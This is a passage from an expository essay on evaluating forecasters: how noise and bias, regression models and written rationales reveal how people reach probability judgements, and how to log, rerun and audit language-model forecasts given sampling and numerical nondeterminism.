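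They estimate that removing all the noise would cut forecasters' Brier scores by roughly half, about as much as removing all the bias and supplying all the missing information together. Untrained individuals had 0.32 units of information and 1.02 of noise, so about three-quarters of the variation in their readings was noise. The "superforecasters", whom the organisers picked from the top 2% each year, had 0.60 units of information and 0.28 of noise, so about one-third of their variation was noise. Selection explains part of this gap, because an erratic forecaster is unlikely to reach the top 2%. A randomised comparison gives better evidence that people can become less noisy. Training in probability improved individuals' scores from 0.21 to 0.19, almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had intended it to reduce bias.

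An outsider can't use these estimates in the ceiling formula, because the volunteers never answered the same question twice with the same information. The model's noise also includes repeatable mistakes that a formula could predict perfectly, such as trusting the wrong coin toss.

### Hoffman's warning

A formula that predicts a person's judgements as well as possible still might not describe how the person thinks. Hoffman gave the example that, for two positive numbers X and Y, X + Y always equals √(X² + Y² + 2XY), although the first expression needs only one addition and the second also needs squares, products and a root. Even perfect predictions of someone's judgements therefore can't show which calculation the person did, if either.

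He called such formulas *paramorphic*, a word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystal structures differ. Similarly, a regression can describe a person's judgements correctly at one level without establishing the process that produced them.

One psychologist described judging sociability from patterns in a set of personality scores. A formula built to follow that description, with interactions and curves, correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's judgements, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. A weighted sum can closely approximate many other rules, so this doesn't prove that the psychologist was adding up scores.

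When cues are strongly correlated, even someone who does use a weighted sum may be using different weights from the ones in the formula. Suppose Iris relies on inflation and wage growth, which correlate at 0.95 across the economies she sees. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, she gives inflation a weight of 0.8 and wage growth 0.2. Her repeat correlation is 0.64, as before. The table compares her real weights with two wrong sets. The last column shows each formula's output for an economy with inflation one standard deviation above average and wage growth one below.

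| Weight on inflation | Weight on wage growth | Correlation with her answers | Output when the cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.79 | −0.6 |

Reversing her weights lowers the correlation by only about 0.01, because inflation and wage growth nearly always rise and fall together. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the weight on inflation would run from roughly 0.1 to 1.5, so the outsider couldn't tell which cue mattered more to her. This uncertainty hardly affects prediction. People who want good decisions sometimes don't estimate weights at all, and *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

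The choice of formula matters for a counterfactual test. If the outsider changes inflation and leaves wage growth alone, the first formula predicts a large change in Iris's forecast and the third a small one. The outsider can avoid this problem by inventing cases in which the cues vary independently, but some of these economies will look strange, and Iris may not judge them as she judges real ones.

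A formula can also give weight to something the person never looked at. Hoffman borrows a textbook example in which one cue correlates with the judgements at 0.4, another doesn't correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. The regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.80 and the second −0.57. If the cues are headline inflation and energy prices, and the judgements are Ruth's forecasts of a rate rise, the negative weight suggests she thinks expensive energy makes a rise less likely. But she may have looked only at core inflation, which excludes energy prices. The regression would then be reconstructing core inflation by subtracting energy prices from headline inflation. Hoffman proposed multiplying each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgements and dividing by the square of the formula's overall correlation. This gives energy prices a relative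 weight of zero, but it gives all the weight to headline inflation, which in this case Ruth didn't use either.

### Questions with no common cues

Judgement analysis works best when someone makes many similar judgements from the same short list of facts, as a loan officer or a weather forecaster might. Questions in forecasting tournaments vary much more. The tournament that Satopää and colleagues studied asked about German and Spanish bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. A forecaster might answer a hundred of these questions, but the facts that matter for one are irrelevant to the next, so a regression would have no common set of inputs. Satopää and colleagues make a similar point about the lens model, which requires researchers to know far more about the forecasters and the world than they could in the tournament. Their model avoids the problem by using only the final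 probabilities and the outcomes, so it can't reconstruct how anyone reached a particular forecast.

An outsider could describe every question using a few general cues, such as how often events of that kind happen and how much time is left. A formula based on these cues might show that Iris usually starts from the base rate and lowers her forecast as a deadline approaches. One tournament question, from September 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. The formula would leave out anything Iris knew about Serbia. If it gave 20% and she said 60%, the extra 40 points could come from a news report, a misunderstanding or noise. Asking her again with the same material might rule out noise, but the formula wouldn't help decide between the other two.

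The outsider could add the news report as another cue, but if it is relevant only to this question, the regression will give it whatever weight turns 20% into 60%. The formula would then match the forecast exactly, whether or not Iris had read the report.

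## Whether people's stated reasons match their judgements

Iris gave Serbia a 60% chance of becoming an EU candidate when her formula gave 20%. A regression couldn't explain the difference, but her rationale might. If she wrote that a news report had persuaded her, that would explain the extra 40 points, provided she knew what had persuaded her and reported it honestly. Psychologists have been testing since the 1970s whether people know what persuaded them, though mostly in shoppers and students rather than forecasters.

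### What forecasters write

Most tournament forecasts come with little or no explanation. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected 426,909 predictions on 441 yes-or-no questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They kept only predictions with more than about ten words of explanation in English, dropped those whose explanations were mostly quotations, and required at least five predictions from each person. That left 55,099 predictions, or 13%, from 2,284 of the site's 23,530 forecasters.

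They then compared the 500 most accurate of these people with the 500 least accurate, after adjusting the Brier scores for the difficulty of each question. The better forecasters wrote more (69 words on average against 47), used more numbers, hedged more, quoted outside sources more often and wrote more about the past. A language model trained on the explanations could tell the top 100 forecasters from the bottom 100 with 74.5% accuracy, and the top 1,000 from the bottom 1,000 with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

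In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked for particular kinds of reasoning, including the use of a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. In a 2019 tournament, for example, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is the start of a base rate. The researchers trained software on 200 rationales to recognise comparison classes. They used another program to measure *dialectical complexity*, meaning how far a writer weighs competing views against each other. The figures here come from their manuscript, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from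 Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, so the published ones may differ slightly.

They applied both measures to 27,507 rationales by 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, and to 69,263 from the Good Judgment Project, a team in the 2011–2015 tournament that Satopää and colleagues also studied. Use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18 in the 2019 data and 0.32 in the older data. For dialectical complexity, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.28. The largest of these correlations, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

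Training may explain some of the link between writing about base rates and forecasting accurately. The Good Judgment Project taught some of its forecasters to use comparison classes, and the training made them more accurate. But Satopää and colleagues traced nearly all of that improvement to reduced noise. Trained forecasters could therefore have written more about base rates and forecast better even if the base rates didn't determine their numbers.

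A rationale can predict a forecaster's skill without describing how they reached the forecast. If two skilled forecasters answered the same question and swapped rationales before submitting them, the software would identify them as skilled just as easily, because skilled people wrote both texts. But neither text would explain the forecast submitted with it.

In the project's last year, forecasters also ticked a box to show whether they had considered a comparison class. Their average answers correlated at only 0.29 with what the software found in their rationales, and predicted accuracy less well (0.15 against 0.33). Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the software's scores, which correlated at only 0.52 with human ratings of the same kind of text. Neither measure shows whether a comparison class affected the forecast, because a forecaster can look up a base rate, describe it and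 then ignore it.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Testing whether a reason drove a judgement means checking whether the judgement would have been different without it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many experiments in which researchers changed one detail of a situation and then asked participants what had influenced them.

In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance.

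In another experiment, which is closer to forecasting, sixty students estimated how the average student had behaved in three psychology experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This single case moved their answers strongly towards it for some estimates but not for others, yet they said they had relied on it moderately for every estimate.

People also reported influences that weren't there. Students who watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall rated it about the same as students who watched in quiet, yet 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

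Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, much as a stranger would, rather than by observing their own reasoning. If so, strangers should give the same answers, and Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee during her interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant in four ways and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the details.

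| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants correctly reported what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the observers guessed just as accurately, presumably because everyone knows that academic credentials are supposed to matter. On the other three ratings, the participants' reports were close to useless but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

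Ruth's rationale for her 90% would probably not meet this standard. She cited low inflation, but any economist who knew nothing about her could have given the same reason to expect a rate cut. An unusual reason would be somewhat better evidence, because an outsider would be less likely to guess it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people would be especially unaware of what they called the mechanics of judgement, such as the order in which things appear or a number seen just beforehand. Nobody says a pair of stockings is better because it is on the right, since that seems absurd. They also expected reports to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget what they saw and rely more on general theories.

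### Stated weights and fitted weights

Judgement analysis is another way to check a forecaster's self-knowledge. An outsider can ask Iris how heavily she relies on inflation, wage growth and unemployment, then compare her answer with the weights estimated by regressing her forecasts on those three variables.

Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed comparisons of this kind in 1971, mostly with clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the review concluded that people had poor insight into how they weighted information, and that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of the studies had also found some agreement. This was nearly the only evidence they could find of people reporting accurately on what had influenced them.

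Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training. Clinicians learn which test scores indicate severe illness, and brokers learn which ratios to look at, so they may be reciting a rule they also happen to follow. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking people how much weight they would give each factor before they see any cases, or asking a broker how much weight the average broker gives each one. If those answers predict the broker's judgements just as well, the broker's report on the actual judgements adds nothing.

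The fitted weights can be wrong too, because cues such as inflation and wage growth often rise and fall together. If Iris said she relied on both equally when she relied mostly on inflation, her past forecasts could hardly prove her wrong. Correlated cues may also explain some of the discrepancies in the old studies.

### What the critics objected to

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that others may have named a different influence that really was more important.

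*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that their own data don't hold up once demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to guess what an experimenter wants, are considered. For example, when an experimenter apologises for a noisy saw, a student may feel it is polite to say the noise mattered. The article also rejects comparing participants' explanations with observers' guesses as a test of whether participants know how they made a judgement. A participant who could see exactly how she had judged an applicant's intelligence would still agree with an observer who guessed correctly, so their agreement doesn't show that she was guessing.

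Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. Each correlation in the table is calculated from five points, one for each detail in the file. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a strong positive or negative relationship.

An average effect also can't show which individuals were wrong about their reasons. In another of the experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. But about half of those who gave the expected answer would probably have given it anyway, so a student who said "My mother uses Tide"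 may well have been giving the real reason.

### Explaining a choice they hadn't made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether individuals would give reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

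Participants immediately noticed the switch in only 46 of the 354 switched trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. People missed switches between similar-looking faces no more often than switches between dissimilar ones. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then they immediately detected no more than 27% of the switches between dissimilar faces.

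Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so their explanations can't have been correct. Others gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a photograph of a solemn face. Independent raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of switched and unswitched choices.

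An outsider therefore can't recognise a true explanation by how confident or detailed it sounds. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that follow-up interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to say so. The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar trick on shoppers who had chosen between two jams or two teas. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

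Johansson and colleagues' results don't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them, though they mention this as a radical reading, on which truthful reports would be the exception that needs proof. But choosing the prettier of two strangers matters little and has no right answer. A forecaster who had spent an afternoon getting to 70% would probably notice if someone handed back a form that said 30%, but might well miss a change to 65%, and might defend the new number just as fluently.

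### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the best-known defenders of using what people say as evidence of how they think, argued in the 1980s that the value of this evidence depends on what researchers ask for and when. A person asked why they chose some stockings must work out an explanation, but someone who talks while solving a problem may only have to voice thoughts they are already having.

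*Protocol analysis* uses transcripts of people thinking aloud. People should say whatever comes to mind during the task, and nobody should ask them for explanations or particular kinds of information. Reports given right after a short task can also be useful, while the thoughts are still in memory. Even under these conditions, a step that has become automatic leaves no thought to report. An experienced forecaster who sees a familiar kind of question and immediately thinks "about 20%" may have nothing more to say.

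A later meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports the distinction. Thinking aloud barely changed how well people performed a task, whereas having to explain themselves did. This is good evidence that thinking aloud does not disturb the task, but a transcript could still omit an important influence.

Reports from memory are less reliable. Other researchers checked such reports in several tasks and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every one. They recommended testing the accuracy of reports in each case instead of relying on a theory about which kinds are valid.

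Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is compatible with much of this. They said their experiments did not show that people could never report their reasons accurately, and that proving they never could would require interrupting people mid-judgement and coaching them to watch their own thoughts. They considered such procedures too far removed from ordinary life to matter much. For an important forecast, though, it would be quite practical to record the forecaster thinking aloud for an hour, or at least to save their working notes.

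Suppose Ruth's notes show that she entered 90% at 2.05 and first opened the inflation figures at 2.40, when she had to give a reason on the form. The outsider would know that the figures hadn't influenced her forecast, unless she had already seen them elsewhere. If she had opened them at 1.30, they could have influenced it, but the notes wouldn't show how much.

This fits another distinction that Nisbett and Wilson drew. They accepted that people know much about themselves that others don't, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended, but doubted that people can observe how these things combine to produce a judgement. In terms of the formula p = w(I, ε), a rationale is better evidence of the information in I than of the weighing w.

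Early notes also protect against a change of mind that the forecaster doesn't notice. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on school busing, the practice of transporting pupils to racially integrate schools. High-school students gave their opinions on busing and discussed it in small groups a week or two later. In each group, a student secretly working for the researchers argued against the others. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked for their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers, these students on average remembered having opposed it. An expert who changes a forecast during a panel discussion could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to write down private judgements first, as in SHELF and IDEA.

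### Writing for a reader

Forecasters who know exactly what influenced them may still have reasons to write something else. If their employer rewards accuracy, they have no particular reason to explain themselves well, but rewarding good explanations encourages them to write what whoever grades them wants to read.

The Good Judgment Project tested this in its fourth year by assigning about 2,000 forecasters to be judged on their accuracy, on how closely their rationales followed its training guidelines, or on both. The first guideline was to provide comparison classes and calculate base rates. Karvetski and colleagues report the following averages for that year's trained forecasters, with accuracy in standard deviations above the mean.

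| | Words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 46 | 0.01 |
| Working alone, judged on rationales | 62 | 0.00 |
| Working alone, judged on both | 58 | 0.09 |
| In a team | 54 | 0.21 |
| In a team, judged on rationales | 73 | 0.18 |
| In a team, judged on both | 68 | 0.22 |

Judging people on their rationales made them write about a third more and left their accuracy about the same. Some of the groups had only 82 people, so small differences in accuracy mean little. Across all four years, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this kind of accountability added 21 words and improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the effect of training. The forecasters may have thought harder without much benefit, or thought no differently and just written more for the people grading them.

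It probably matters when people learn that they will have to justify a forecast. Those who know beforehand may look for counterarguments and change the forecast, while those who find out after choosing a number can only change their explanation, unless they are willing to revise the number.

Team members had to justify their forecasts to each other, and they had little reason to repeat what everyone on the team had already read. In the 2019 tournament, where forecasters could see each other's rationales, those who quoted more were no more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that quotations and sources may matter less when everyone can already see them. An outsider who reads one rationale without the rest of the discussion could easily miss the fact that mattered most.

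### From 65% to 70%

The forecasters in 2019 could also see each other's probabilities, so a forecaster could have taken a number from the crowd and then written a rationale that never mentioned the crowd.

Suppose that before giving his 70% chance of a rate cut, Tom looks at a forecasting website, where the crowd's forecast is 65%. He then finds that the bank cut rates at 15 of the last 20 meetings (75%) at which inflation was this low. He settles on 70%, halfway between the two figures. In his rationale he writes, "The bank has cut at 15 of 20 similar meetings. I've gone slightly lower to be cautious."

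The numbers fit exactly, so an outsider would conclude that Tom started at 75% and took off five points. The outsider could test this by giving Tom the same question with one of the figures changed.

| Crowd's forecast | Cuts at similar meetings | Forecast implied by the rationale | Forecast from Tom's real method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 of 20 | 70% | 70% |
| 65% | 5 of 20 | 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 15 of 20 | 70% | 57.5% |

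If the outsider changes only the base rate, Tom's forecast falls by 25 points instead of the 50 his rationale implies. The base rate did influence him, so his rationale is incomplete rather than invented. Changing only the crowd's forecast is more revealing, because his rationale implies it would make no difference. But the outsider would think to try this only if they knew Tom had seen the crowd's forecast.

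Tom may have left the crowd's forecast out of his rationale because his colleagues could see it too, or because copying looks lazy. He may also not have realised how much it influenced him, like the students who reported the same moderate reliance on a number whether or not it had affected them. His rationale would read the same in each case. An outsider with a log of what the website showed Tom, and when, could tell that the crowd might have influenced him. Having Tom enter a forecast before the site shows him the crowd's would be better still. If he entered 75% and then changed it to 70%, the outsider could see the influence directly.

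Starting from the crowd's forecast is reasonable, because the crowd is often more accurate than any one person in it. But treating Tom's forecast as independent of the crowd leads to mistakes. If his employer averages his 70% with the crowd's 65% to get 67.5%, it intends to weight them equally. But half of Tom's forecast came from the crowd, so the crowd gets three-quarters of the weight and Tom's base rate only one-quarter. The employer would also misinterpret his track record if it credited his accuracy to base rates alone.

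### What a rationale is still good for

An outsider can check Tom's claim about the 20 meetings without knowing whether it influenced him, because the bank publishes its decisions. They can also ask which meetings he considered similar, and whether the figure would change much if he had chosen differently. If he wrote that he expected inflation to stay below 2% until the meeting, the next monthly inflation figure could prove him wrong before the bank decides. If his rationale discusses the June meeting when the question is about July, he has misread the question, which nobody could tell from the number 70 alone.

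A good rationale can also help other forecasters, even if its author thought of it only after choosing a number. Zong and colleagues describe work by Schwartz and others, who gave one group's explanations to another group as tips and examined how people changed their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues add that explanations with more words such as "though" and "whereas" were associated with more accurate changes.

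Early rationales may also help identify good forecasters. Zong and colleagues had a language model rank forecasters who were held back from its training, using only the first explanation each had written. Of the 100 it ranked highest, 67 were in the better half. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast found 62 and required knowing the outcome, which the trained model did not need.

Correcting a forecast for an error in its rationale is harder than finding the error. Suppose the outsider checks the bank's decisions and finds that it cut rates at 12 of the 20 meetings, not 15. If Tom had followed the method in his rationale, the right count would have given 55%, which is 60% minus five points. His real method would have given 62.5%, the midpoint between 60% and the crowd's 65%.

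## Running a language model's forecast again

Tom can't make his forecast again from scratch, because he remembers the crowd's 65% and the number he settled on. A language model queried through a provider's programming interface (API) normally starts each run with no memory of the last one, so an outsider can ask it the same question a hundred times. Studies of human forecasters rarely include such reruns. Rerunning a model's forecast is quick and costs little money, but it requires a complete log and a model that still exists.

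### What the log has to contain

A forecasting system usually takes several steps to produce the number it publishes. In the system in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), for example, a language model writes five search queries about the question. Software uses these and the question itself to find the 20 closest documents. The model rates the documents for relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten that score at least 4. The model then summarises the kept documents in bullet points and forecasts five times, and the system takes the median.

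To repeat all this, an outsider needs the following records.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The outsider may rerun a different model with the same name |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | The outsider has to guess the wording and any advice that came with the question |
| Search queries | The outsider can't tell whether the model overlooked a fact or searched for it and found nothing |
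| Pages the search returned | Repeating the queries brings up today's pages |
| Sampling settings | The outsider doesn't know how much the answers should vary |
| Every output, including failed ones | Nobody can recompute the forecast or see how far the answers disagreed |
| Code that combines the outputs | Several rules may fit the published number |

Running a forecast again requires more than the model's name. *The Corroboration Illusion* compares two forecasters that both use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One has the settings above. The other is instructed to stress base rates and discount speculative reports, and it reads at most five documents, each with a relevance score of at least 5.

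The separate outputs matter even when everyone knows the rule for combining them. Suppose the employer of Iris, Tom and Ruth puts the interest rate question to a system like this, and the five answers are 62%, 68%, 70%, 71% and 90%. If the employer saves only the median, 70%, nobody will know that one of the answers was 90%.

The code that combines the answers also determines what happens to unreadable ones. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other in small artificial markets. In the first attempt, only 36% of the bets were readable, because many agents ran out of space before stating one. The code replaced each unreadable answer with an even spread of bets, and these replacements produced the pattern of winners and losers. Checks that Qian had fixed in advance caught the fault, but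 an outsider who had only the agents' final wealth would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Saved answers, saved inputs and the live web

With a complete log, an outsider can recompute the forecast from the saved outputs, rerun the model on the saved inputs, or let the system search the web again.

Recomputation does not require running a model. Qian stored the responses to all of the roughly 43,000 requests in a file of about 20 megabytes and published it. Anyone can run the analysis program on the published results and get every number in the paper, offline and at no cost. Buying a fresh set of answers would cost about $139. When Qian had to replace the computer midway through the experiment, the new one loaded the finished runs from the file, so Qian did not have to pay for them again.

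The free version, like any recomputation, reuses the stored answers. In another part of Qian's experiment, 20 agents chose among 16 positions, with one payment drawing them towards one position and a second payment drawing them towards another. Qian repeated one combination of payments eight times with different random starting points. Seven times the agents gathered at or near the first position, and once they ended up almost exactly at the second. Recomputation will always reproduce that seven-to-one split, but a new $139 run might not. Although these were toy markets rather than forecasts of real events, recomputing a stored forecast has the same limitation.

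A rerun on saved inputs and a fresh search of the live web are most useful together. If the logged forecast is 70%, and new runs average 71% on the saved pages and 85% on the live web, nearly all of the 15-point increase comes from the new pages.

If a forecast is rerun after the event, a live search may find the answer. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, collected 450 runs on 15 Metaculus questions while the events were still in the future. Their system failed to store one of the runs, and they didn't replace it because the new run would have come after the event. Their public files also omit the text of the questions, which Metaculus's terms don't allow them to redistribute, but include the question numbers and a program that fetches the text from the site.

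### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

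pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 2 they become 55% and 45%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, a run often isn't repeatable, because the scores can change slightly between runs.

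Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, which the software can split in different ways.

Horace He and others at the company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that the main cause is the way servers group requests into batches. They disagreed with the common explanation that it is parallel processors finishing their parts of the sum in an unpredictable order. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains their argument, a provider's server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but customers don't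 control which other requests share it. The company says, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that batch sizes vary with the load on the server and that the problem also affects servers without graphics processors.

Batch size has a small direct effect on token probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much the probability of the most likely token varied with batch size when four small models solved maths and programming problems. The average standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with a common number format that keeps two or three significant digits, and less than 0.1 points with a format that keeps about one more digit.

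Differences this small usually leave the most likely token unchanged. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can reverse their order, and all the text after that point can differ. This is more likely to happen in long reasoning traces. If rounding changed one token in a thousand, a 2,000-token trace would have an 86% chance of at least one change. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), processing one request at a time doesn't guarantee identical outputs, even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero.

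In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) simulated groups of model agents that influenced each other's opinions over several rounds. The connection failed during the fifth round of one 64-agent simulation. Itkin restarted it from the beginning with the same model, prompts, settings and seeds, but the new run differed from the rounds already saved. Itkin used the whole new run because its later rounds would not have followed from the saved ones.

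### How much the answers vary

When a model forecasts the probability of a single event, repeated runs often give fairly similar answers. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five complete runs on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation across a question's five runs averaged about four percentage points, so two runs would typically differ by four or five. Two runs of the much smaller model in *The Corroboration Illusion* differed by six points on average, and 12% of its forecasts flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five answers.

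*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model three times for a forecast based on each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between the survey responses, and 4% came from differences between repeated forecasts for the same response. That corresponds to a repeat correlation of about 0.96, compared with 0.876 and 0.836 for the two people in Hoffman's study of intelligence ratings. The tasks were very different, though, and the 96% share depends on how varied the inputs are. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that answers 50% to every question is perfectly consistent.

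Runs can disagree much more when the answer is a name or a place. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, on 296 questions such as which court would hold a certain hearing. They ran each question ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As the temperature rose, the share of a question's runs that gave its most common answer fell steadily from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, then fell to 33% at 2.0, where 8% of the model's answers lacked the required format.

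Agreement can fall without affecting accuracy if the wrong answers become more varied. Suppose four runs out of ten give the right court and the other six all name the same wrong one. Accuracy is 40% and agreement is 60%. If the six name six different wrong courts instead, accuracy is still 40%, but agreement falls to 40%. Agreement defined this way can't be lower than accuracy, because all the correct runs agree with each other. At the highest temperature, however, agreement was 30% and accuracy was 33%, which suggests that the researchers matched answers more strictly for agreement than for accuracy.

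So two outsiders could rerun the same questions, both report 37% accuracy, and still have different answers to many of them. They couldn't detect this from the model's stated confidence, which averaged about 50% at every temperature while agreement fell by more than half.

### Models that change or disappear

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and sells access through an API. If the developer withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can rerun its forecasts. The developer can also replace it with a newer version under the same name. Itkin warns that API versions "need not be immutable". One model in Itkin's study had a dated name, qwen3.5-flash-2026-02-23, and another was just called glm-5.2. The dated name identifies the version more precisely, but an outsider still has to trust that the provider hasn't changed the model behind it.

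An outsider also can't always control the model's settings. The provider of Qian's model rejected any request that specified a temperature. Reber and colleagues didn't set a temperature or a seed, so the provider's defaults applied. If the provider later changes those defaults, the same request will no longer produce the same range of answers.

Saving several runs of each question makes an unannounced change easier to detect. Suppose that runs vary with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and that the log has 70% where the outsider now gets 60%. If each figure comes from one run, the gap is about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, so it could be chance. If each figure is the average of five runs, the gap is nearly four times the standard deviation of the difference between two such averages, so something has probably changed, though not necessarily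 the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* suggests that an auditor might be able to detect differences in a provider's hardware, batch sizes or server load by comparing repeated outputs.

The outsider can download and keep an open-weight model's weights, so the developer can't withdraw or replace that copy. The log should identify the file by its *digest*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. For one installed model, Itkin recorded the digest as well as the name, "qwen3.8:latest", because that name could refer to a different file a month later. A digest doesn't prove that the file is the developer's official release.

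A model with open weights may still give different answers when it is run again, because another computer may round differently. But an outsider who runs the model can control the batches, and Thinking Machines Lab has released code intended to make the results independent of batch size. The drawbacks of using an open model are the cost of the hardware and the possibility that a closed model would have forecast better.

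### What a single run hides

Comparing several runs can also show which assumptions a forecast depends on. Reber and colleagues define a *crux* as a factual sub-question on which a model's runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the forecast. One of their questions was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. The importance of a rival airline's recent bankruptcy would be a crux if the runs differed on it, but Frontier's cash position would not be if every run described the airline as short of cash.

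To find cruxes, a model compares every pair of runs on a question and lists the facts on which they conflict. This takes many runs, so Reber and colleagues used two sets of forecasts to test two methods that need fewer. One has a model predict the cruxes in advance, and the other searches for them in a single run.

| | Metaculus | College basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 15 | 59 games |
| Runs per event | 30 (29 for one event) | 9 |
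| Evidence | Each run searches the web | Three stored reports on each team |
| Forecasting model | gpt-5-nano | gpt-5.4-nano |
| Model predicting the cruxes | gpt-5.4, which sees only the question | gpt-5.4-nano, which sees all the reports |
| Overlap between predicted and actual cruxes | 39.9% | 13.4% |
| Overlap after shuffling | 70.9% | 39.2% |
| Events with less overlap than after shuffling | 13 of 15 | 55 of 59 |

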